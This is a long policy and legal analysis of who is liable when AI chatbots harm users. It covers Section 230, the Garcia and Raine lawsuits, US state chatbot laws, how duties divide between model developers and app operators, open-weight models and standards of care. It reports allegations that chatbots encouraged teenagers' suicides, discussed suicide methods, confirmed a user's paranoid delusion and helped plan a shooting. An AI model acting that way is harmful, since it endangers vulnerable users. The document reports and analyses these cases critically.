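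Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information, so two parties can be responsible for the same sentence. Many courts ask whether the company "materially contributed" to what makes the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for Congress, gives the example of Roommates.com. A federal appeals court protected the site for its open text box, where users described the roommate they wanted, but not for its search tools, which filtered listings by sex and sexual orientation.

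Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about the dentist. If it shows him a link to the post and a short extract, it works much like a search engine, which courts have protected from liability. If the chatbot made up the rumour, there is no other author to hold responsible, except perhaps the patient who asked. The hard case is a chatbot that finds the post and repeats the accusation in its own words.

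Supporters of immunity argue that a chatbot produces nothing until a user prompts it and builds its answers from other people's writing. Two trial courts have protected search engines that automatically suggested defamatory search terms, and predicting the next word works similarly. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, relies on a 2023 Supreme Court decision that treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as a passive pipe for users' posts. But that case was about aiding terrorism, and the Court did not interpret Section 230. Twitter's algorithm also delivered posts that users had already written.

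The argument against immunity is simpler. As Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) puts it, the chatbot is the speaker. This is the better reading of the law for most chatbot replies. A user who asks for a libellous story about a dentist shares responsibility for it, but the company loses its immunity if it is even partly responsible.

By October 2025, no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, 2026). Courts have since become more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the start of a case when the claimant says that an AI tool contributed to the unlawful content, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). One of the decisions it discusses, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns Meta's AI tools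 for making advertisements. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think the ruling could make a platform the "creator" of a false advert just for supplying the tool. They also note that the judge had only assumed the claimants' allegations were true.

Even an early ruling like this can matter a great deal. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a company in federal court in California and other western states cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to grant it Section 230 immunity. It must continue the case, which usually means handing over internal documents, and that puts pressure on it to settle.

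### *Garcia* and the First Amendment

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, which ran the companion app Character.AI. She claimed that the app was defectively designed and lacked proper warnings, and that the company had been negligent.

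Character.AI replied that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred Garcia's claims because they were about expression. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a related argument based on users' right to receive information. If chatbot output had no protection, a government could dictate which political views chatbots could express. Garcia's lawyers answered that speech requires an intention to communicate and that non-humans have no free speech rights, citing a 1983 decision about a talking cat for the second point.

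In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She allowed the company to raise its users' rights but declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. This left the question open, and she could have returned to it with more evidence. People have often read more into the ruling than she decided. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that worked on Garcia's case, took it to mean that the outputs "are not protected speech", and Psychiatric Times (2026) describes it in much the same way.

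Accounts of her ruling on product liability differ too. Tech Justice Law says that she found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for companies, says the question remained open. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. A complaint that the app did not check ages would count as a claim about the app itself, while a complaint about one cruel sentence probably would not. Many complaints will fall in between, such as one that designers tuned an app to plead with users who try to leave.

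In January 2026, ten months before Garcia's trial was due to start, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and those of several other families. Her case leaves a preliminary ruling by one federal trial judge. No higher court reviewed it, and other courts can follow or ignore it.

A ruling that chatbot output is speech would not end these cases either, because the First Amendment does not protect all speech. Psychiatric Times cites *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in which a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 for encouraging her friend's suicide, largely by text message.

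Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Disney has made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to the company's technology and is hiring much of its staff. Anyone with an unpaid claim against Character.AI will probably have to compete with its other creditors for payment, while another company continues to use the technology under its own name.

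### *Raine* and the cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and discussed methods. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

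AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer many of his questions about self-harm and directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines or people he trusted. These referrals may help OpenAI show that it took care. But they also show that the software detected the danger more than 100 times and the conversations continued, so OpenAI will have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen the risk.

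Many similar suits followed. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve of them, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination means that one judge handles trial preparation, so the same arguments aren't repeated in several counties. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

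One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT for schoolwork since 2023, and his father said the family had never worried about it. The suit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers, and helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

Some claimants never used the chatbot. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports on a suit over the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. The family says ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. In Florida, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss her case, arguing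 that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Product defects and negligence

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service and the families call it a product because different liability rules apply to each. Under strict liability for defective products, the maker of a hairdryer that catches fire because of a bad design is generally liable even if its engineers were careful. Services are covered by negligence, so a customer burned by a hairdresser has to prove that the hairdresser was careless.

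*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service rather than a product. That precedent favors OpenAI. The European Union settled the question through legislation by including software in its new Product Liability Directive. In the United States, each state's courts have to decide whether software is a product, and they could reach different answers.

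If ChatGPT is a product, the families can prove a design defect in California in two ways. They can show that it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and few parents expect a homework tool to discuss suicide methods with their son. Or they can show that the risks of the design outweighed its benefits, usually by pointing to a safer alternative. The allegation about copyright filters would help them here because it suggests that OpenAI already had a safer alternative.

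If courts treat ChatGPT as a service, the families can still sue for negligence, but the argument would be about the company's conduct rather than the software. A jury would hear how long OpenAI tested a model, what its staff warned about and what other companies did. OpenAI could win by showing that it took reasonable precautions, even if those precautions failed in one case.

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT generated false information about him, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge found that ChatGPT's disclaimers meant no reasonable reader would take the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors counted against a finding of negligence. The ruling is less useful to OpenAI in the suicide cases, because disclaimers about factual errors don't prepare users for a chatbot that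 encourages suicide.

Some claims go to private arbitration, so a judge never decides whether the company is liable. A Texas court sent two families' claims against Character.AI to arbitration in April 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of tort lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025). A Maryland court did the same with a defamation claim against Microsoft. Companies usually rely on an arbitration clause in their terms of use, and arbitration keeps the arguments and evidence largely out of public view.

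### Causation after a suicide

Both kinds of claim require proof that the chatbot caused the death. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions, for instance when the defendant had custody of the person or had caused an uncontrollable suicidal impulse. Neither exception easily fits a chatbot company.

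Causation is also hard to prove on the facts. The company will point to the person's other troubles, and some people turn to a chatbot only when they already feel desperate. California's test helps the families because the chatbot need only have been a substantial factor in the death, not the sole cause. They still have to persuade a jury that the death would probably not have happened without the chatbot.

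In suicide cases involving chatbots, plaintiffs have a dated record of what the person said and what the chatbot replied. Such evidence is rare in other suicide cases. If the logs show that a boy asked about homework in September, mentioned sadness in November and was encouraged to die in March, a psychiatrist can testify about how his thinking changed. The record helps the company if he raised suicide in his first conversation and the chatbot kept urging him to call someone. The logs contain little about what happened at school or at home.

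### The attorneys general

A state that sues over misleading advertising does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a death. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The complaints cite the company's age rating of 12 or 13 and over, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

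The states' suits may be easier to win than the families'. They concern what OpenAI told the public, so Section 230 gives OpenAI little protection, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The states still have to show that the claims were false or misleading, which will require evidence of how often ChatGPT does harm. Any penalties would normally go to the states, not the families.

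### California, New York and the laws of 2026

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations, so like Canada's Bill C-34 it can reach general-purpose chatbots. Its main requirements are:

- The operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service, and must publish it.
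- The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. The operator must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.
- From July 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many crisis referrals it made.

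Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Suppose the 15-year-old whose companion chatbot encouraged her to hurt herself lives in California, and the operator had no protocol. The statute sets the requirement, so she would not have to argue about what reasonable care means for a chatbot, but she would still have to show that her injury resulted from the violation. If the operator had a sound protocol and its software missed her message, it could argue that it had complied.

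New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also regularly remind users, adults as well as children, that the chatbot is not human. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a violation lasting a year.

Peart and colleagues point out that both laws deal with expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not distress that emerges gradually through ordinary conversation. The reminders every three hours that the chatbot is not real may not help much either, including for lonely users who see it as their only friend. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) cites concerns that users will learn to ignore them and that constant warnings could harm vulnerable people.

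Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Washington are among the states that legislated in 2026. The laws in Washington and Oregon matter most for liability because both let users sue. Washington's law also restricts techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as simulating loneliness when the child tries to leave. This restriction is similar to Australia's emotional-intimacy amendment, but it should be easier to enforce because it names particular behaviours.

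### What Congress has and has not done

Several federal bills would change who can sue or what companies must do, but none of them had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Require age checks and keep minors off AI companions | Introduced in both chambers; does not appear to have passed either |
| Kids Online Safety Act (Senate version) | Require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors | Approved by a Senate committee on 5 August |
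| House child-safety package | Add online protections for children, without that duty of care | Passed by the House on 29 June |
| AI LEAD Act | Treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court | Introduced in 2025; does not appear to have advanced |

The House and Senate disagree mainly about the duty of care. Birnbaum reports that the House version does not require companies to "exercise reasonable care" (*Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026). Several senators have called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

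Even if the Senate prevails, chatbot companies might not have a duty of care. Earlier versions of the Kids Online Safety Act covered social media, video games, messaging and streaming, and a standalone chatbot fits none of these well. The chatbot rules in the Senate package are narrower, requiring privacy safeguards and "family accounts" through which parents can manage a child's use. All these bills will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers agree on them first.

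The AI LEAD Act would do more for the families than any of the others, because it would settle whether a chatbot is a product. It would come too late for most existing cases unless Congress applied it to past injuries.

### Would federal law override the states?

Congress can pre-empt state laws, or replace them with a federal statute. In 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law to replace many of them, with an exception for child safety.

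An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general pre-emption law since, so the state chatbot laws stand unless a court strikes them down. The exception for child safety might not preserve all of them in a future deal, because laws like New York's also protect adults. The wording of any pre-emption clause would also determine whether families could still sue under ordinary state injury law. If a weak federal statute blocked those suits, families would be worse off than with no federal statute.

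### Should Congress write a duty of care?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require developers and operators to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for it, and publish the results. It argues mainly that companies can drop voluntary commitments that become inconvenient. It also cites Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy organisation, which rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October because the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

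The history of the lawsuits supports the argument for a statute. Setzer died in February 2024, and nearly three years later no jury has ruled on whether a chatbot company is liable for a death like his. A statute would set companies' duties before another death occurs. Proving causation would still be difficult, but Congress could give a regulator the power to act without a victim.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, makes the industry's case. The foundation is a think tank that receives funding from technology companies. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. She opposes blanket bans and age verification, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards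 aimed at documented harms.

The patchwork of state laws is a burden, especially for small operators, but that is a reason to adopt a single federal standard, not to make it weak. Parental controls do nothing for adults, and parents who see no danger are unlikely to switch them on. Ambrose makes a stronger case for targeted safeguards, since a company can test whether its chatbot refers suicidal users to a crisis line. But Congress could have both targeted safeguards and a general duty of care by pairing the duty with codes of practice, as British workplace safety law does.

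## Who is responsible when one company builds the model and another runs the service?

Most online-safety laws place their duties on the company that runs the service. A developer has those duties mainly when it runs a public service of its own, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. This works for problems an operator can fix, such as weak age checks, but less well when the harm comes from the model's training, which a small operator cannot change. It hardly works at all for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge.

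### What each company can see and change

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain from the developer, through one or more companies that adapt the model, to the user. For a chatbot on a phone, an app store usually sits between the operator and the user. One company can fill several of these roles. The table covers the case where the developer keeps the model on its own servers and other companies pay to send requests to it.

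| | Can usually see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results, and the text that passes through its servers | The model's training, its refusals, and whether an app can use it at all |
| Company that adapts the model | Its own extra training data and tests | The model's behaviour, including its safeguards |
| Operator | Accounts, declared ages and conversation histories | Standing instructions, filters, memory and age checks |
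| App store | The app's description, age rating and reviews | Whether people can find and download the app |
| User | Their own conversations | What they ask, and when they stop |

Some problems are easier for the company that builds the model to fix. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that stopping a model from generating prohibited content is more reliable than making every downstream company build its own safeguards. The blogger arcanistzed points out that a small operator can adjust the interface, instructions and filters but probably cannot retrain the model. Canada's bill would require operators to reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a human, and training the model prevents this more reliably than giving it instructions does.

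The operator is better placed to fix other problems, such as those that depend on knowing a user's history. The developer may receive the message "I can't do this any more" without any information about whether it comes from an adult tired of work or a child who wrote about suicide last week. The operator has the child's account and her earlier messages.

### Where the law puts the duty

Section 226 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines the "provider" of a user-to-user service as the entity that controls who can use the service, and the provider of a search service as the entity that controls the search engine. Both definitions include the words "and that entity alone". Ofcom's *Regulation checker* confirms that the provider is responsible for the safety duties. If a social network rents its chatbot from an AI developer, only the network has these duties.

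The wording is looser for pornography services, where the provider is whoever controls which content appears. Anyone who makes a content-generating tool available on the service counts as controlling what the tool generates. This rule omits the words "that entity alone", so Ofcom could perhaps treat the developer of an image tool as a provider alongside the operator.

Canada's Bill C-34 mentions the developer and the operator separately when it defines a chatbot, but imposes the duties only on operators. Australia's approach is similar. The Australian Government's consultation paper *Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) says online service providers are best placed to manage the risks of their services.

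The EU does more to divide duties among companies. Its AI Act has separate rules for those that supply general-purpose models, those that build systems on them, and those that use the systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the EU's code of practice normally have 14 days to give downstream companies the documentation they need. The documentation helps a small operator learn about a model's weaknesses but not repair them.

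In the United States, Colorado's 2026 AI law divides fault between developers and the companies that use their systems according to how much each was to blame (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026). But it does so only in discrimination cases.

A few rules can apply whether a company builds the model or runs the service. The UK's image-generator offences can apply to a developer as well as an operator, and so can the EU's nudification ban if the developer has its own image app. A developer that publishes only a model might argue that the EU ban does not apply to it, because the ban covers AI "systems", which the AI Act distinguishes from models.

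### When a companion app encourages self-harm

Suppose three people run a companion app that uses a large developer's model. They give the model standing instructions to play a devoted girlfriend and never break character. A 16-year-old boy tells it that he wants to hurt himself, and the model, still in character, encourages him.

The developer could have trained the model to drop any role when a user mentions self-harm. The operator wrote the instruction that kept the model in its role, did not check the boy's age, and had no program to detect a crisis. If another company had trained the model further on romantic fiction, that might have weakened its safeguards. The app store had accepted an age rating of 12 and over.

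In the UK, the Online Safety Act may not cover the app at all. If the app could search the web, the operator would have duties but the developer still would not. In Australia, the operator will have a duty of care once the new law takes effect. In Canada, the operator would have to interrupt the conversation if the bill covered such a small app. The developer would probably have that duty for its own chatbot but not for the app, even though both run on the same model.

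Compensation law can apply to the developer as well as the operator. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers the makers of defective components, so the boy could claim against the developer if the model was defective. An American family could sue both companies, and the proposed AI LEAD Act would make such claims easier by treating AI systems as products. Suing the developer matters most when the operator has little money, because a company with €50,000 in the bank could pay only a small part of a €2 million judgment.

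The family would still have to show that each company contributed to the harm. Many legal systems then apply joint and several liability, which lets the family collect the full amount from either company and leaves the two to argue over their shares. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) says those shares are very hard to prove for AI. It suggests borrowing from American pollution-cleanup law, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. The burden of proof would fall on the companies, which have the training records and the logs. The paper also argues that a developer should owe less if a company downstream removed its safeguards, which seems fair as long as the developer had not made them trivially easy to remove.

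### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In the standard economic analysis of accident law, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, because that party will then have a reason to do so.

If responsibility goes to the company that can prevent a harm most easily, the answer is clear when one company can fix the problem alone. When 500 apps use the same model, the developer can train it once to handle suicidal messages, while separate fixes would repeat similar work 500 times, so the developer should be responsible for that risk. The operator should be responsible for checking users' ages because it can do so when they sign up, while the developer has no direct contact with them.

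The answer is less clear for the boy's app, which is safe only if both companies act. To illustrate the problem with invented figures, suppose that self-harm encouraged by the app causes €1 million of expected harm a year, and that each company could take a precaution costing €100,000.

| Who takes precautions | Total cost of precautions | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company | €0 | €1,000,000 |
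| One company | €100,000 | €700,000 |
| Both companies | €200,000 | €100,000 |

Both companies should act, since the second precaution costs €100,000 and prevents another €600,000 of harm. If only the operator is liable, it will take its precaution, but the developer will have no financial reason to take one. If they split the liability equally, each avoids at least €150,000 in liability by spending €100,000, so both will act.

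If both companies are large, the operator could pay the developer to make the model safer. But a three-person operator cannot negotiate the training of a model that thousands of other customers use. It may also have too little money for the full €1 million to affect its decisions, since it can lose no more than it owns.

Kretschmer and colleagues therefore favour joint liability for chat systems that companies keep updating, at least for risks that arise from how people use them. They note that the company in direct contact with the user may lack the knowledge or technical ability to fix a harmful answer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would instead make each company liable for the layers it controls. That rule is simpler but hard to apply to the boy's conversation, because the failure came from both an instruction never to break character and a model that obeyed it even then.

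Joint liability has drawbacks too. A developer that could be sued over every small app might refuse to serve small apps, or insist on monitoring their users' conversations. Kretschmer and colleagues also warn that a heavy burden on developers favours the largest firms, which can most easily bear the legal risk. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) rejects both broad immunity and broad liability, and argues that the law should encourage specific technical safeguards. A reasonable compromise would leave the main duty with the operator and give the developer a narrower duty to build in a few protections that no customer's instructions can switch off, starting with how the model responds to suicidal users.

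### Why open-weight models are harder

All of this assumes that the developer can still change the model or cut off a bad customer. It can do neither once it has published the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer can no longer observe or trace how people use the model. Users can remove its safety features and any marks that label its output as AI-generated.

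Other people's copies of a model survive when its developer deletes its own. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after the model-sharing site Civitai deleted some of its models, users uploaded them again to Hugging Face, the largest library of open models. They also built a separate website to help people find the new copies.

Laws aimed at operators still work if a company builds an app on an open model, since the company is the operator. Kretschmer and colleagues would make that company the first party liable, because it chose to adapt the model for a particular purpose. But if the man with his colleague's photograph runs an image model on his own laptop, there is no service to regulate, so only the criminal law applies, and it can be enforced only if someone finds out.

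Hosting platforms are one place where a regulator can still act. Hugging Face lets anyone run models in a web browser through demonstration pages called Spaces. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), Bouchaud and Semenzin examined the code of popular Spaces that generate images or video and found that only 3% checked the output for harmful content and none checked the user's request. Seven of nine leading image-editing models undressed an AI-generated person when asked.

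The same researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which returned an error message instead of a picture, and logged 1,081 requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and most of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualise someone in an uploaded picture. About 7% of the sexual requests targeted a child. The researchers call 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise the Spaces as sexual. However, the share may be lower for open models in general, because people refused by commercial image editors have a reason to look for unmoderated ones. MLex reported in July that the European Commission was examining the findings.

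Australia already regulates these platforms directly. eSafety's *Fact sheet registration DIS Standard* (2024) defines a "model distribution platform" as a service that makes AI models available and lets users upload them. According to a letter in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), such a platform may have to set and enforce a rule that its users take steps against the misuse of models to generate child exploitation or pro-terror material. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face added such a rule to its terms for everyone who uploads a model. If it does not enforce the rule, it risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The new duty of care will replace this standard around the end of 2027.

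The developer's best chance to prevent harm is before release. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to offer a model through their own servers first, and to publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for a tiered system in which developers withhold any model they cannot release safely. Both proposals would still allow open release of most models. However, a trial on the developer's servers will not show what people can do with a model once they have removed its safeguards.

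### Can publishing a model be a crime?

In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), two prosecutors and two legal scholars applied German criminal law to invented cases in which a user generates CSAM. They concluded that the user is the main offender, but that the person responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding and abetting. German law does not hold companies criminally liable, so the defendant would be an executive, a researcher or an independent developer.

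To get a conviction, the prosecutor has to prove intent, which can include foreseeing the crime and accepting the risk, but not mere carelessness. State-of-the-art safeguards make a charge unlikely, while missing or outdated ones suggest that the defendant accepted the risk. A ban on CSAM in the terms of use is no defence, and may help the prosecutor by showing that the developer foresaw the problem. If someone else has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, though the original developer could still be liable.

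The timing rule is the most troubling part for open release. Safeguards have to be up to date at each request if a company hosts the model, and at each download, not just at publication, if people download it. A researcher who posts an image model with the best safeguards of 2026 and forgets about it could therefore face legal risk if someone downloads it in 2029. She may not be able to update or remove it, because some research archives are permanent.

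Critics could object that this would end open release, because a cautious developer's only safe choice would be not to publish. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues concede that the law may unintentionally criminalise researchers who share open-weight models. Ending open release would be a real loss because, as Kretschmer and colleagues note, outsiders can inspect open models, which may make them more robust and secure than closed ones.

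The objection is strong but overstated. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent, and under the analysis, safeguards must be good at the time of download but need not be impossible to remove. The analysis is also only a theory so far. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues know of no pending criminal case against an AI provider, and they accept that other German lawyers might disagree with them. But they recall that in 1998 a Munich court gave the head of the internet provider CompuServe's German business a two-year suspended sentence because customers had accessed CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year, but providers waited until 2007 for a law that settled their position. Researchers could stop publishing models during a similar wait.

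A narrower offence would avoid much of this. The UK's offence targets tools made or adapted to generate CSAM, and the EU was negotiating a similar one in March, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). The United States has no federal law that explicitly bans such tools. In December 2025, the foundation, which finds and removes CSAM online, counted 202 custom models on one dark web forum. Some of the models imitated known victims. An offence based on purpose covers the people who make those models without threatening a researcher who publishes a general-purpose model.

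### What contracts can and cannot shift

Companies can agree in advance who will pay by using an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another company's losses. A developer might require the companion app's owners to repay it for any claim their users bring. Or it might promise to protect its customers against claims caused by the model, which would be worth far more to a small operator.

These promises don't bind the boy, because he signed neither contract. He can still sue whichever company the law makes liable. An indemnity also helps only if the company that gave it can pay. If the developer pays the family €2 million and the app's owners have €50,000, the developer loses at least €1.95 million, even with a full indemnity. Developers therefore have a reason to check a customer's safeguards before supplying the model.

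The more serious risk is that a powerful developer uses its standard terms to shift every cost onto operators that cannot fix the model. Kretschmer and colleagues would prohibit developers from using such terms to pass on the duty to correct unlawful output.

For open-weight models, the only contract is usually the licence that comes with the download. Standard open-source licences such as Apache and MIT cannot forbid particular uses, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Some developers write their own licences that forbid certain uses. But copyright may not protect model weights, since it requires a human author, which would weaken a developer's legal claim against someone who ignores the terms. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warns that responsible-use licences have no court precedents and can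 give developers a false sense of security. Even a valid licence is of little use against an anonymous user, because the developer would have to discover the breach, identify the user and sue, and the user would still have the model.

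## How much care is enough?

None of these laws requires an AI company to prevent every harm. They differ in how easily a company can justify leaving out an expensive safeguard. Under American negligence law, a company can usually skip a safeguard that costs more than the harm it would prevent. Under the September draft of Australia's duty, a company could generally skip a safeguard only if its cost were far out of proportion to the risk. The British and Canadian standards are less precise and leave more to the regulator.

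### Four legal standards

The UK's Online Safety Act requires "proportionate" measures against illegal content. What is proportionate depends mainly on the findings of the company's own risk assessment and on its size and capacity. The Act therefore requires less of a forum run by three volunteers than of a large social network with the same risk.

Australia's draft required a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Australian Government defined this as what a company could reasonably have done at the time, given the likelihood and severity of the harm, what the company knew or should have known, and the measures available. The last factors are cost and loss of privacy, including whether either is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". Apart from privacy, the definition closely follows the one in Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011.

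The wording may have changed since. *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* (Johnson and Ambrose, 2026) describes a later version of the bill that called for "appropriate action" to ensure a safe environment and "effective measures" against the risks a company identifies, with guidance on what counts as appropriate and effective. If Parliament dropped the words about gross disproportion, companies will find it easier to argue that a safeguard costs too much.

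Canada's bill would require measures "adequate to mitigate the risk". According to DLA Piper, adequacy depends on factors including how well the measures work, the size of the service, and the operator's technical and financial capacity. The bill sets out these factors for social media but not for chatbots. On an ordinary reading, a measure that barely reduces the risk is inadequate however much it cost. An operator accused of a breach could still raise a due diligence defence by showing that it took all reasonable care, and cost would be relevant to that defence.

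American negligence law requires a company to be as careful as a reasonable company would have been in the same circumstances, and a jury usually decides whether it was. Other companies' practices are relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be careless. A chatbot company therefore cannot win just by showing that its competitors have no crisis detection either.

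| | Standard | When cost can excuse a company | Does its size count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Proportionate measures | When a measure is out of proportion to the risk | Yes |
| Australia (September draft) | So far as reasonably practicable | Mainly when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk | Not listed |
| Canada (bill) | Adequate to mitigate the risk | Not stated for chatbots | Only stated for social media |
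| US negligence | Reasonable care | Usually when the cost exceeds the expected harm | Usually not |

### The Hand formula and the gross-disproportion test

The best-known account of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour, while the man in charge of it was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). An owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if:

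B < P × L

If a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, only the reduction counts. American juries rarely do this arithmetic, because judges normally ask them what a reasonable person would have done. But lawyers and economists often use the formula to explain why some precautions are reasonable and others are not.

English courts developed a stricter test for workplaces. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), part of a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The board, which ran Britain's coal mines, had a statutory duty to make the roadway secure unless that was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave out a safety measure only if it proved that this burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

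Courts have never set a ratio for gross disproportion. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that safety spending could be justified at up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, and up to ten times for high risks to the public.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a companion chatbot has two million users (all figures in this example are invented). Its operator could add a program that looks across each user's recent conversations for signs that the chatbot is encouraging self-harm, and a small team to fix the problems the program finds. The program and team would cost A$3 million a year. The operator expects them to prevent ten serious injuries a year and values the loss from each injury at A$200,000.

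The expected harm that the safeguard prevents is:

2,000,000 × 1/200,000 × A$200,000 = A$2,000,000 a year

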